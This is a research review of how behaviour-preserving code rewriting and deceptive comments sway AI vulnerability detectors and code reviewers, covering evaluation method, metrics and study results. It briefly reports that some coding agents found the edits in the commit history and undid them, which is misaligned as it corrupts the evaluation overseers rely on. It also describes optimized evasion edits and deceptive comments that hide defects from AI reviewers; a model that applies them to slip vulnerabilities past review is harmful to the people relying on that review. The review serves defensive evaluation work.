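# Semantics-preserving code changes and the reliability of AI code reviewers

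## How to test whether rewriting misleads a reviewer

AI systems now review proposed code changes before developers merge them into a project. A semantics-preserving change, or rewriting for short, alters the text or structure of code but not what it does, yet it can change such a system's verdict. To test for this, an evaluator gives the reviewer code with a known defect, then a rewritten version that behaves identically, and compares the two verdicts. Because the behavior is the same, the correct verdict is too, so if the verdicts differ, one of them is wrong. The same test works for a detector, which labels a single function as vulnerable or not, and for an AI reviewer, which reads a proposed change and approves it or asks for corrections. Most of the work is ruling out other reasons for a changed verdict: a wrong label, a rewrite that altered the program's behavior, the presence of the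 original in the model's training data, or randomness in the model's output.

### What the author knows

The evaluator first decides which kind of author the test should simulate. One is a developer who tidies a function before submitting it, without regard to the reviewer. Another knows that a model reads every change but never sees its verdicts. An adaptive author sees the verdicts, or knows which defense is in place, and adjusts the change accordingly.

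Random rewriting represents the first of these authors reasonably well and the last one badly. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents (models that can search and edit a project's files and run its code) on rewritten repositories, selecting the transformations, files and places to edit at random, without feedback from the agents. They chose this design to obtain a lower bound on the harm that rewriting can do, since the average harm across rewritings can't exceed the harm from the worst one. Suppose a reviewer catches a certain defect in nine of ten possible rewritings. An author who picks a rewriting at random gets the defect past the reviewer one time in ten, while an author who can find the one the reviewer misses succeeds every time.

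*CODEMORPH* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a gap in a different task, code completion. When a search favored rewritings that left the code least similar to the original, a model's accuracy was 15% lower on average than when rewritings were chosen at random. The search did not use the model's answers. A low failure rate under random rewriting is therefore encouraging for ordinary refactoring, in which developers tidy code without changing what it does, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer can withstand someone trying to mislead it.

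### Code with reliable labels

Next the evaluator needs code that is known to be vulnerable or secure, and the large public datasets are an unreliable source. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to find a commit (a saved set of changes to a project's code) that fixed a vulnerability and label the code before it vulnerable and the code after it secure. But some fixes span several commits, and a fixing commit often includes refactoring or test updates as well, so a function can be labelled vulnerable only because it was refactored in the same commit as the fix.

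Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, checked all 35,849 entries labeled vulnerable in three widely used datasets. They used AI agents to rebuild old versions of the software and look for an input that triggers each alleged defect. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0% and left 22.3% undecided; the remaining 1.5% yielded no usable measurement. They also rescored five existing detectors against the corrected labels, without retraining them, and all five did worse on both datasets they examined.

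A wrong label can distort the results of a rewriting test whether or not the reviewer changes its verdict. Suppose a safe function is mislabeled as vulnerable, and the reviewer flags it. If the reviewer no longer flags the function after the rewrite, the test counts this as a missed defect, even though the new verdict is correct. If the reviewer still flags it, the test counts a repeated error as robustness. A few hundred defects, each confirmed by a proof-of-concept exploit (an input that triggers the vulnerability), are therefore more useful for this test than tens of thousands of inferred labels.

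Examples of sound code need to be chosen as carefully as defective ones. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which presents a dataset of about half a million functions, acknowledges that functions untouched by a fix may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities, so some apparent false alarms may be correct. The evaluator can instead use the fixed version of each defective function and at least confirm that the exploit no longer works on it, though the fix may be partial.

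### Code the model has seen before

Public collections of vulnerabilities are also likely to be in the training data of modern models, so high scores may reflect memory, as *OpenAnt* (2026) warns. A model that recognizes the original code can give the right verdict from memory. If rewriting stops it from recognizing the code, it finds fewer of the vulnerabilities. Newly written code would not show a drop from this cause, because the model has not memorized it. A test on memorized code therefore overstates how well the reviewer does on original code, and may also overstate the effect of rewriting.

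*RepoReasoner* (2026) found that every model it tested did worse on rewritten but logically identical code, and takes this as evidence of memorization. But a model that had never seen the code might also do worse if it relied on familiar style. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) offers a way to distinguish these explanations. It estimates how predictable each original program is to the model, a sign of earlier exposure, and checks whether performance drops more on the more predictable programs.

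It remains unclear how much memorization affects results on vulnerability data. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) examined eight models on 19 benchmarks and found unexpectedly little advantage from memory on CVE-Fixes, a collection of published vulnerabilities with their repairs. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) added vulnerabilities published after the model's training date and found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors. Neither result covers every reviewer. With little extra effort, a tester can include some defects that are newer than the model or come from private code, and check whether rewriting has the same effect on them.

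### Choosing the rewritings

The evaluator should fix the set of rewritings before seeing any verdicts, and should not assume that a published rewriting works as described. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 such transformations in 28 publications and implemented 39 of them from four shared code repositories. They read up to 20 transformed functions for each and found that 23 of the 39 transformations changed what the code did. They found no errors in the other 16, but a check of that size cannot rule them out.

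A harmless Python function shows how easily this happens:

```python
def combine(a, b):
    return a + b
```

Changing `a + b` to `b + a` preserves behavior for numbers but not for strings. With "ab" and "cd", the original returns "abcd" and the new version returns "cdab". Mahmud and colleagues therefore swap operands only where a type-inference tool establishes that both have types for which order doesn't matter. They are equally careful with the rest of their 14 transformations, which include swapping the branches of a condition and renaming local variables. Even code that never runs can change behavior, because a Python class can inspect its own list of methods and act on the result.

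The more places a tool skips out of caution, the milder the test. Of the 16 transformations that Hort and colleagues kept, only four could be applied to every function in their test set, and the average function allowed about six. An evaluator should therefore report how many items each transformation changed, since a short function may look robust only because few transformations applied to it.

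### Checking that behavior is unchanged

Mahmud and colleagues count a rewrite as semantics-preserving only if, on every possible input, the original and rewritten programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same external effects, and either both halt or both run forever. No procedure can decide this for every program, so evaluators use partial checks.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves unproved |
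|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text is well-formed code | Whether it builds, and everything about what it does |
| Compiling | The parts fit together well enough to build | What the program computes |
| Running the test suite | The tests give the same results as before | Behavior on inputs the tests never try |
| Rerunning a proof-of-concept exploit | The known defect is still present and the same input still triggers it | Whether anything else changed, including whether a second defect appeared |

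The reversed `combine` function would pass the first two checks, and would also pass the third if the tests used only numbers. Compiling a function outside its project is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Zhang and Chen note, an extracted function may compile without a guard that existed elsewhere in the program.

The validation by Mahmud and colleagues is a good model for the third check. They used three Python projects with large test suites: SymPy, for symbolic mathematics (12,994 tests); sqlfluff, which checks the style of database queries (10,060 tests); and xarray, for labeled arrays of data (19,917 tests). They applied each transformation separately, at every place it fitted, so that any changed test result could be traced to a single transformation. Each time, they ran the whole suite and compared each test's result with its result on the untouched project. No test result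 changed under any of the 14 transformations.

Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited to the behavior the tests cover. The rewritten repositories in the experiment also combined several transformations, and the researchers did not rerun the tests on each repository. They reasoned that a chain of behavior-preserving steps preserves behavior, which is true if every step is safe on every program. But the tests showed this for only three projects, where each transformation was applied to ordinary code and never to the output of another. When practical, an evaluator should also check the final rewritten code.

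Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, check each finished version by rebuilding the program, running its own test suite and replaying the known exploit. They claim only equivalence "modulo" the tests. The test suite covers intended behavior, and the exploit covers the one unintended behavior that the experiment depends on. If the exploit stops working, the defect may be gone or may just need a different input. Zhang and Chen make the general point that failing to trigger a defect does not prove its absence. The practical answer for the evaluator is to drop the item.

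Rao and colleagues use an easier check. They compile the rewritten code and have three language models judge whether it still means the same as the original. This is better than not checking, but it is awkward evidence in a study of whether rewriting misleads models, because the same rewrites may mislead the judges.

Undetected rewriting errors can make a reviewer's correct judgments look wrong, so they do not simply cancel out. If a rewrite accidentally repairs the defect, a correct approval looks like a miss, and if it adds a defect to sound code, a correct objection looks like a false alarm.

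### Running the pairs

The evaluator then runs the reviewer on each original and its rewriting with the same model, instructions, and limits on time and tools, starting a fresh session each time so that nothing carries over. If the reviewer is agentic, meaning that it can search the repository and run code, the evaluator should also keep it from finding the edits in the commit history. In the experiments of Mahmud and colleagues, some agents found the edits there and restored the original code, which invalidated the comparison. The evaluator should also leave the project's test files unchanged so that the standard of success stays the same.

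The evaluator must decide in advance what counts as catching a defect, because an AI reviewer may block a dangerous change for an unrelated reason, such as a badly named variable. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) scores the decision to block separately from the reviewer's comments. For the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit, it treats an actionable security finding rated Critical or Major as a decision to block, then grades the comments against a rubric written for that case. Separate scores are especially important when testing rewritten code, because a reviewer may object to its unusual style. If the reviewer blocks the original for the defect and the rewritten version for its style, it has missed the defect in the rewritten version, but a score based only on verdicts would not show this.

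### What to count

Four measures are enough for most tests. Recall is the share of vulnerable items that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags. The evasion rate is the share of defects caught in the original code that the reviewer misses after rewriting. Complete resistance is the share of those defects that it still catches under every rewriting tested. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) introduced complete resistance in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*. They also measure evasion only among defects caught in the original code, because a defect the reviewer already misses does not need to be hidden.

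In a hypothetical example, a reviewer sees 100 defects and catches 80, a recall of 80%. Rewriting A hides 20 of the 80 and rewriting B hides 24, with 8 defects hidden by both. The evasion rate is 20/80, or 25%, for A and 24/80, or 30%, for B. An author who can choose either rewriting for each defect can hide 20 + 24 − 8 = 36 defects, or 45% of the 80. The reviewer catches the other 44 under both rewritings, so complete resistance is 44/80, or 55%. Measured against all 100 defects, worst-case recall is 44%, down from 80%.

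The joint evasion rate cannot be calculated from the two separate rates. If all 20 of A's evasions had been among B's 24, adding A would have gained the author nothing, and the joint rate would have stayed at 30%. With no overlap, it would have been 55%. The evaluator therefore has to record the results for each defect. Complete resistance cannot rise as rewritings are added, so two reviewers can be compared fairly only on the same ones. It also means little without recall. A reviewer that catches 20 of 100 defects, and still catches 18 of them under every rewriting, has a complete resistance of 90% but a worst-case recall of 18%.

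A reviewer that rejects everything would score perfectly on all of these except the false alarm rate, and that rate is misleading when defects are rare. Suppose a reviewer with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate checks 1,000 changes, of which 10 are defective. It raises 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly six in seven of its alarms are false. On a test set of 500 defective and 500 sound changes, the same reviewer would raise 400 true alarms and 25 false ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be false. The share of defective items varies just as widely between datasets. In figures that Kaniewski and colleagues compiled, vulnerable items make up 48% of Devign, 2.9% of PrimeVul and 0.7% of ReposVul.

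The evaluator should also measure false alarms on rewritten sound code. A reviewer may keep its recall under rewriting by flagging anything unusual. If its false alarm rate in the example rose from 5% to 10%, it would raise about 99 false alarms alongside the same 8 true ones, and the developers would soon stop reading them.

### Separating the effect from chance

Language models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, the setting that should make them deterministic. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, trace this to rounding errors that depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests a server is handling at the same time.

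Randomness alone can produce a high evasion rate. Suppose a reviewer flags every defect with a probability of 80%, whatever the code looks like. On 100 defects, it catches about 80. Shown exactly the same code again, it misses about 16 of those 80, which is an evasion rate of 20% with no rewriting at all. Complete resistance falls further, because each repeat is another chance to miss a defect. Two repeats would bring it down to 64%, and ten to about 11%. Real reviewers are more consistent than this on most items, but some randomness remains. To account for it, the evaluator reruns the unchanged original as many times as there are rewritings, computes the same measures, and attributes only the difference to rewriting.

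In the same imaginary rerun, the reviewer would also catch about 16 of the 20 defects it missed the first time, so losses and gains balance. McNemar's test relies on this balance. The evaluator sorts the defects into four groups: caught in both versions, missed in both, caught only in the original (losses), and caught only in the rewriting (gains). Defects with the same verdict in both versions don't show which version is harder. If rewriting makes no difference, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With b losses and c gains, the original approximate form computes (b − c)²/(b + c). For small numbers, the exact form uses binomial probabilities directly.

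Rewriting A in the worked example hid 20 defects. If it also revealed 4 that the reviewer had missed before, the exact test gives a probability of about 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If it revealed 16, the probability is about 0.6, and the 25% evasion rate may be noise. Gains of that size do occur. For the two small models that Hort and colleagues tested, verdicts moved from vulnerable to sound in 25% of cases and from sound to vulnerable in 24%. *CyberDual* (2026) applies the test to paired AI reviews of the same code. Among the pairs that disagreed, 21 went one way and 6 the other, giving p = 0.006.

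Comparing the two recall figures as if they came from separate sets of code is a common mistake. Defects that are hard to find in one version are also hard to find in the other, and ignoring this usually overstates the uncertainty, by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case that Kübler and colleagues work through. A real decline can then be mistaken for noise. McNemar's test requires the items to be independent, so ten rewritings of one defect, or ten runs on the same code, should not be counted as ten defects.

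The best way to divide repeated runs depends on the question. Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original and once on each of 20 random rewritings. They show why running each rewriting once is best for estimating an average. Rewritings differ in difficulty, with variance σ², and the agent's own randomness adds variance ν. If R runs are divided among rewritings, with K runs on each, the variance of the estimated success rate is (Kσ² + ν)/R, which is smallest when K is 1. With invented values of σ² = 0.04, ν = 0.16 and 20 runs, the standard error is 10 percentage points for 20 rewritings run once each, and about 13 for four rewritings run five times each.

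With only one run per rewriting, though, an evaluator cannot tell a reviewer that occasionally fails on every rewriting from one that always fails on a few. An adaptive author would benefit far more from the second. To find such cases, the evaluator has to run each rewriting that produced a miss several more times, counting only the new runs.

It takes more runs to reliably measure a rewrite's effect on a single item than its average effect over many items. Zhu and colleagues found that the gap between original and rewritten code differed by at most 2 percentage points whether they ran each task once or nine times. With 20 runs on each side, Mahmud and colleagues could distinguish a change on an individual item from chance only if it was at least roughly 25 points.

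## How often rewriting misleads models that judge single functions

In most tests, ordinary rewriting lowers a detector's average score by between almost nothing and a sixth, but the set of defects it catches can change more than the average shows. Edits optimized to fool a model do far more harm. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, five of six models missed at least 87% of the defects they had caught in the original code when the code's author could choose among five kinds of edit.

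### Ordinary rewriting

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, ran the largest of the tests of ordinary rewriting. They gave a selection of their better-performing models 23,144 C and C++ functions, 694 of them vulnerable, before and after four rewritings. One splits a compound condition into separate ones, one converts one kind of loop into another, and one reverses a comparison, so that `a < b` becomes `b > a`. The fourth negates a condition and swaps its two branches. In a harmless Python function, it would turn this:

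```python
def fee(member):
    if member:
        return 0
    else:
        return 5
```

into this:

```python
def fee(member):
    if not member:
        return 5
    else:
        return 0
```

When a rewrite could be applied at several places in a function, the researchers made a separate copy for each place, producing 48,182 copies in all. Each copy differs from its original by a single edit, so this is a mild test.

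Splitting conditions lowered performance by 1.3% on average and swapping branches lowered it by 15.8%, with the other two rewritings in between. The study's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound functions that the model passes. Guessing scores 50%, and the five smallest models scored 72% to 78% before the rewriting. For a model in that range, a 15.8% fall would remove roughly half of its advantage over guessing.

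Li and colleagues suggest that swapping branches moves related lines further apart, so the model has to follow data over a longer distance. The small models also read only the first 512 tokens (words or fragments of code) of a function. The researchers found that in 1,473 (27%) of 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the part the model could read was the same in both versions. In a long function, swapping two branches could push the defective lines past this limit, and the model would then miss the defect.

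One small model, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average. Li and colleagues credit its pre-training, which rewarded it for treating altered versions of the same code as alike. But an average can stay stable while individual verdicts change, because changes from vulnerable to sound can offset changes from sound to vulnerable, as they nearly did in the experiment by Hort and colleagues. An author who wants one particular function to pass still benefits if its verdict changes from vulnerable to sound, however many other verdicts change the opposite way.

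The results in *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) show how much an average can hide. The detector extracts a slice of the program, made up of the lines connected to a suspicious data path, and a language model judges the slice. The researchers rewrote the slices in three ways. A fourth rewriting, removing comments, changed nothing because the slices contain none. They measured F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and is low if either is low.

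On FormAI, a collection of synthetic programs, F1 stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. On PrimeVul, which contains real vulnerabilities, it fell from 0.62 to 0.49 in the worst case. The results on SVEN, a third collection, which the researchers had kept out of the detector's training, are the most instructive:

| Rewriting applied to SVEN | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% | 0.70 |
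| Parameters renamed | 56% | 70% | 0.61 |
| Code added that never runs | 62% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Body moved into a separate function | 62% | 87% | 0.70 |

When the researchers added code that never runs, accuracy rose slightly but recall fell by a third, and the detector missed at least 34% of the defects it had caught before. Accuracy didn't fall because the detector flagged less code overall, which cut false alarms by about half. The reverse happened on PrimeVul, where moving the function's body into a separate function raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.68 but lowered precision from 100% to 68%, so a detector that had raised no false alarms now raised many.

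Lekssays and colleagues rewrote the extracted slices rather than the original functions, so their test covers the detector but not the extraction step. In use, the extraction would run on code that its author had already rewritten. It might discard an irrelevant addition, which would help the detector, or miss the relevant lines, which would hurt it.

### Finding the right reason

After a rewrite, a detector can also give the same verdict but no longer identify the right reason for it. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, count a vulnerable program as caught only if the model flags it and names the true root cause. They call the resulting score reasoning F1. Another model, GPT-5, compared each explanation with the known cause, and its judgments matched those of human coders about 95% of the time.

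To test rewriting, Lu and colleagues took 100 small programs, 20 for each of five types of weakness, from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection written to test security tools. They removed comments and function names that revealed the answer, then applied 26 rewritings, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They did not change the lines that cause each defect. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two of the researchers independently checked that it still did the same thing. Five programs failed and needed revision.

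Rewriting the code lowered the average reasoning F1 of the ten models from about 53 to 27 on a scale of 100, a loss of 26.7 points. When the prompt named the type of weakness to look for, the average fell from 62 to 48, a loss of 14.5 points. Some of the strongest models lost the most. Without the hint, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69 to 23 and Grok-4 from 69 to 24, while QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model, fell from 89 to 72. With the hint, Gemini fell from 96 to 80 and Grok-4 from 93 to 73. The hint therefore offset much of the loss from rewriting, which suggests that these models can often follow the rewritten code but do not always look in the right place.

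Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, as its score rose from 51 to 58 with the hint. Lu and colleagues read its answers, found that it had recognized that the code was rewritten, and suspect that its training included similar cases. Its recall rose from 52% to 79% while its precision fell from 51% to 46%, so its score may have risen partly because it more readily flagged code that looked tampered with.

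A model that flags the right program for the wrong reason scores nothing here, so these losses are not a direct count of missed defects. A developer given the wrong reason may still repair the wrong line and leave the defect in place. Models also give wrong explanations for code that has not been rewritten. In a separate test on 114 real vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, Lu and colleagues found that 30.3% of correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation.

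The researchers regard the Juliet result as a lower bound because the programs are short and simple, but it could also overstate the effect of rewriting. They do not make clear whether they also stripped the original programs of comments and names that give away the answers. If they did not, some of the drop comes from removing those hints. Juliet is also public, so the models may have memorized some of the originals. The 26.7-point drop is good evidence that something in a program's text affects a model's explanation, but weaker evidence of how much neutral rewriting would reduce performance on unfamiliar code.

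### Names and calls that mislead

Neutral rewriting removes or rearranges evidence. An author can also add false evidence, without optimizing anything. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on the security of AI systems for code, tested this on samples of up to 200 C and 200 C++ functions. Most of their six edits gave variables or functions misleading names, or added decoy calls. They measured the relative change in accuracy, so a model that went from 60% to 48% would score −20%. Averaged over the edits, the seven models ranked as follows:

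| Model | Mean relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4% |
| UniXcoder | −6.1% |
| o3 | −13.2% |
| Qwen3 | −14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −14.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −19.1% |

GPT-4o's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a model that is already often wrong has little accuracy left to lose. On C++, its accuracy rose by an average of 6.7% over four of the edits, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to its low accuracy on one test set before editing.

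UniXcoder had the best score on unedited code, with an F1 of about 0.85 against 0.61 to 0.66 for the language models, though it had the advantage of training on functions from the same dataset. It lost 6.1% here, against 0.1% under the neutral rewritings of Li and colleagues. The two studies used different data and measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a model that tolerates structural changes can evidently still be misled by names. Among the language models, Gemini scored highest on unedited code and lost the most, so a good benchmark score is little help in predicting which detector will stay accurate when code is rewritten.

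The same edit sometimes pushed models in opposite directions. Adding harmless code made three models more likely to answer "vulnerable" and others less likely. An organization that replaces the model behind its detector may therefore trade missed defects for false alarms, or the reverse, and it cannot predict which from the old model's test results.

### Figures that do not hold up

Two smaller studies report much larger effects. Alves and Henriques, in *Robustez de LLMs na Detecção de Vulnerabilidades em Contratos Inteligentes*, tested four open-weight models on 143 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Each model read a whole contract and had to give the type of weakness and the exact line. When the researchers removed all comments, F1 fell by 89% to 99.5%. But the dataset marks its vulnerabilities in comments, so this step also deleted the answers, and the drop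 is very weak evidence of how robust the models are.

Renaming alone, with those markings still in place, cut F1 by between 7.3% and 30.2%, with the largest drop for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest of the four models. But the score depends heavily on whether a model can count lines. When Alves and Henriques numbered the lines of the renamed contracts, the F1 of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.23 to 0.73, more than twice its score of 0.33 on the original contracts without numbers. The same numbering lowered the smallest model's score. The experiment therefore cannot separate renaming's effect on finding a defect from its effect on reporting where the defect is.

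Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga, in *Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors*, report that rewriting lowered the accuracy of two older Python detectors from 97.8% to 59.5% and from 98.8% to 40.4%. The second figure in each pair comes from 42 samples, all of them vulnerable. Accuracy on such a set equals recall, and the detectors' original recall was 80.8% and 91.3%. Using recall as the baseline removes nearly half of the first fall, but it still compares results on different sets of code. Without the detectors' verdicts on the same 42 samples before rewriting, nobody can say how much the rewriting contributed.

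### Edits optimized against a model

The edits discussed so far were fixed in advance, but Sun and colleagues tested edits optimized against a model. They collected 5,000 C and C++ functions labeled vulnerable from three public datasets and gave them to six models. They then applied five kinds of edit to the functions that each model had flagged. They counted an evasion only when the model clearly answered "benign", so unreadable answers and refusals did not count as evasions.

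Sun and colleagues tested three of the models with edits optimized against the model itself and with edits optimized against a different model. For the other three, they ran a full set only of the second kind. The false alarm rates in the table come from a separate set of 500 sound functions, and a dash means they give no figure.

| Model | Recall before editing | False alarm rate before editing | Complete resistance: edits optimized against another model | Complete resistance: edits optimized against this model |
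|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 5.00% | 0.12% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | – | 12.28% | 9.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 0.62% | – |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.00% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 55.96% | – |

CodeAstra, a model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, flagged 3,454 functions before any edits. Only four stayed flagged under every edit optimized against the model. GPT-4o's worst-case recall over all 5,000 functions fell from 46% to 6%, while GPT-5-mini kept a worst-case recall of about 41%.

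Optimizing the edits causes most of the missed defects. When Sun and colleagues renamed identifiers at random, the models missed between 7% and 30% of the defects they had previously caught. In a more direct comparison, the researchers kept the type and length of the edit the same and changed only its content. Random content hid 13.2% of the previously caught defects, and optimized content hid 91.5%.

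Sun and colleagues optimized these edits once and reused them unchanged across functions, and edits optimized against one model often worked on another. A programmer can therefore mislead a detector without access to it, though access can make a large difference. One kind of edit hid 27% of the defects Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had caught when it was optimized against a smaller model, and 93% when it was optimized against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B itself. However, some edits optimized against another model worked better than those optimized against the target.

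GPT-5-mini's 56% therefore may not be its worst case. Sun and colleagues tried one kind of edit that they had optimized against a larger model, and the edit's evasion rate rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one of the five kinds of edit, and they didn't optimize any edits against GPT-5-mini itself.

Chance may have biased the same figure in the other direction. The researchers could not set GPT-5-mini's temperature to zero, so some of its misses may be random. Individually, the five kinds of edit hid between 11% and 28% of the defects the model had caught. Together they hid 44%, compared with the roughly 66% expected if each kind had worked independently, so they tended to hide the same defects. Rewriting may really obscure those defects, or the model may already have been undecided about them. Repeated runs on the unedited functions would help to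 distinguish these explanations, but Sun and colleagues report none for this model.

The other figures are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers repeated the optimization from different starting points for one kind of edit, the evasion rate varied with a standard deviation of 7 to 11 percentage points, and most of the remaining results come from a single optimization. Variation of that size could change the ranking of two similar models, but it could not raise a complete resistance of 0.12% to a respectable level.

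The false alarm rates are a more serious problem. CodeAstra flagged 69.1% of the vulnerable functions and 70.0% of the sound ones, so its alarms were uninformative even before anyone edited the code. GPT-5-mini did distinguish the two groups, but it still flagged more than half of the sound functions. Many of the defects counted as caught were therefore probably flagged by luck. The experiment shows that an author can influence these detectors' verdicts, but not how easily an author could hide a defect from a model that had properly understood it, because the study does not identify which hits came from understanding.

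Label errors add to this doubt, because when a safe function is mislabeled as vulnerable, a corrected false alarm can look like an evasion. Two-fifths of the functions come from BigVul and DiverseVul, which Sun and colleagues themselves describe as noisy.

A tendency to flag everything does not explain GPT-5-mini's better result, however. CodeAstra raised even more false alarms but had almost no resistance to the edits. StarCoder2-15B flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions but continued to flag only about a tenth of them under every edit.

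### Whether models rely on surface cues

The usual explanation for all these results is that detectors rely on wording and layout that tend to accompany defects, instead of working out what the code does. But names are not the main cue. When Li and colleagues replaced every variable name, parameter name and text string with a neutral placeholder, balanced accuracy fell by only 1% on average. Models missed more defects and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that the names had made them more likely to flag code without making them much better at telling which code was defective. Swapping branches, which changes no names, reduced balanced accuracy by up to sixteen times as much.

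Changes to layout also affect some models. PDBERT, which was trained on code with line breaks, lost about 6.9% in performance when Li and colleagues removed them. The models in that experiment generally did best on code formatted like their training data, so they may do worse on anything unfamiliar, and PDBERT need not be treating line breaks as a sign of danger or safety. Unfamiliarity could also explain the losses from swapped branches and part of the losses that Lu and colleagues measured.

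Unfamiliarity cannot explain the effect of the optimized edits. Random content of the same length looks just as strange to a model, yet it hid 13.2% of the caught defects, while optimized content hid 91.5%. The difference must come from what the optimized text contains, even though that text does not affect what the program does. This is the clearest evidence that a detector's verdict can depend on features unrelated to the defect. The tests of misleading names by Wu and colleagues also support this. Models seem to perform quite well without informative names, but a name that contradicts the code can still mislead them.

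The distinction affects how to improve a detector. If unfamiliar code is the problem, training on more varied code should help. If the model responds to irrelevant text, more variety may help only against the kinds of text it has seen. Both problems appear to exist. Unfamiliarity plausibly causes much of the loss under ordinary rewriting, while irrelevant text appears to be the main cause under optimized edits.

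### From single functions to working reviewers

A single function often does not contain enough information for a correct verdict. Whether a pointer can be null, for example, may depend on a check in the function's caller, and Li and colleagues found that most models struggled with defects of this kind. When a model has to guess, a rewrite can easily change its verdict. A reviewer that can look up the caller has to guess less, so rewriting could reduce its accuracy less, but it also reads more text that the code's author controls, which could make the loss larger. Tests on isolated functions cannot show which effect is larger.

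The experiment also left out checks that the optimized edits would face elsewhere. No person read the code, and no static analysis tool, which checks a program by rules without running it, ran alongside the model, so the evasion rates apply to a pipeline where a detector alone decides whether code passes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the edits often look unnatural and that a style checker or naming rule might catch them. The three defenses they tried gave only partial protection, so an organization should not count on the detector itself to flag such edits.

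It is also less certain that the edits preserved behavior here than in the repository-level tests by Mahmud and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. Functions taken out of their projects can rarely run, so Sun and colleagues checked syntax on the full set and compilation on a subset of 1,434 functions. Four of the five kinds of edit always compiled. The fifth, renaming, compiled in 90.9% of cases, and the researchers counted the rest as failed evasions. The other four add only text that the compiler ignores or code that never runs, so accidental changes in behavior are unlikely to explain much of the result.

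It is harder to account for the models' age. Several of the detectors have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and UniXcoder and PDBERT have only 125 million. Apart from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest models in these tests date from 2025, and none of the tests covers the leading proprietary models of late 2026. The results also cannot simply be projected to newer models. GPT-5-mini resisted optimized edits much better than GPT-4o, which suggests progress. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, among the strongest models that Lu and colleagues tested, lost more performance under rewriting than some much weaker ones when the prompt did not say what to look for.

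Cost is one reason for the gap. Alves and Henriques left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because running their full experiment on models of that class would have cost more than $2,000. That is an obstacle for a small research group, but an organization that lets such a model decide which code to merge could easily afford it.

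## Whether misleading comments change a reviewer's verdict

An ordinary comment does not affect how a program runs, so adding one tests how far text can sway a reviewer's verdict when the code stays the same. The published results conflict. In one large test, deceptive comments had almost no net effect on the number of defects that models caught, but in other experiments false statements about code did considerable harm. The difference seems to depend more on how hard the defects are, and on whether the comments' author can adapt, than on how strong the models are.

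### A test of deceptive comments

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 code samples (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one known vulnerability. Each sample had up to eight versions that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, and the others had accurate comments that warned of the defect, neutral comments that didn't mention security, comments that subtly misdescribed the code, or deceptive comments meant to persuade a reviewer that the defect was harmless. Three kinds of more elaborate deceptive comments appeared on only 30 samples.

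Thornton tested five commercial models on all versions of the code and three models with downloadable weights on only the uncommented and deceptive versions. Using up to three sets of reviewer instructions, Thornton ran 9,366 evaluations, of which 417 failed, mostly because one provider's service was unstable. A response counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for that sample's vulnerability. Another 4,646 evaluations tested defenses, such as removing comments, reviewing code both with and without them, and supplying static-analysis findings.

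The main comparison is between uncommented code and code with deceptive comments, under ordinary instructions:

| Model | Caught without comments | Caught with deceptive comments | Defects lost | Defects gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
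| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

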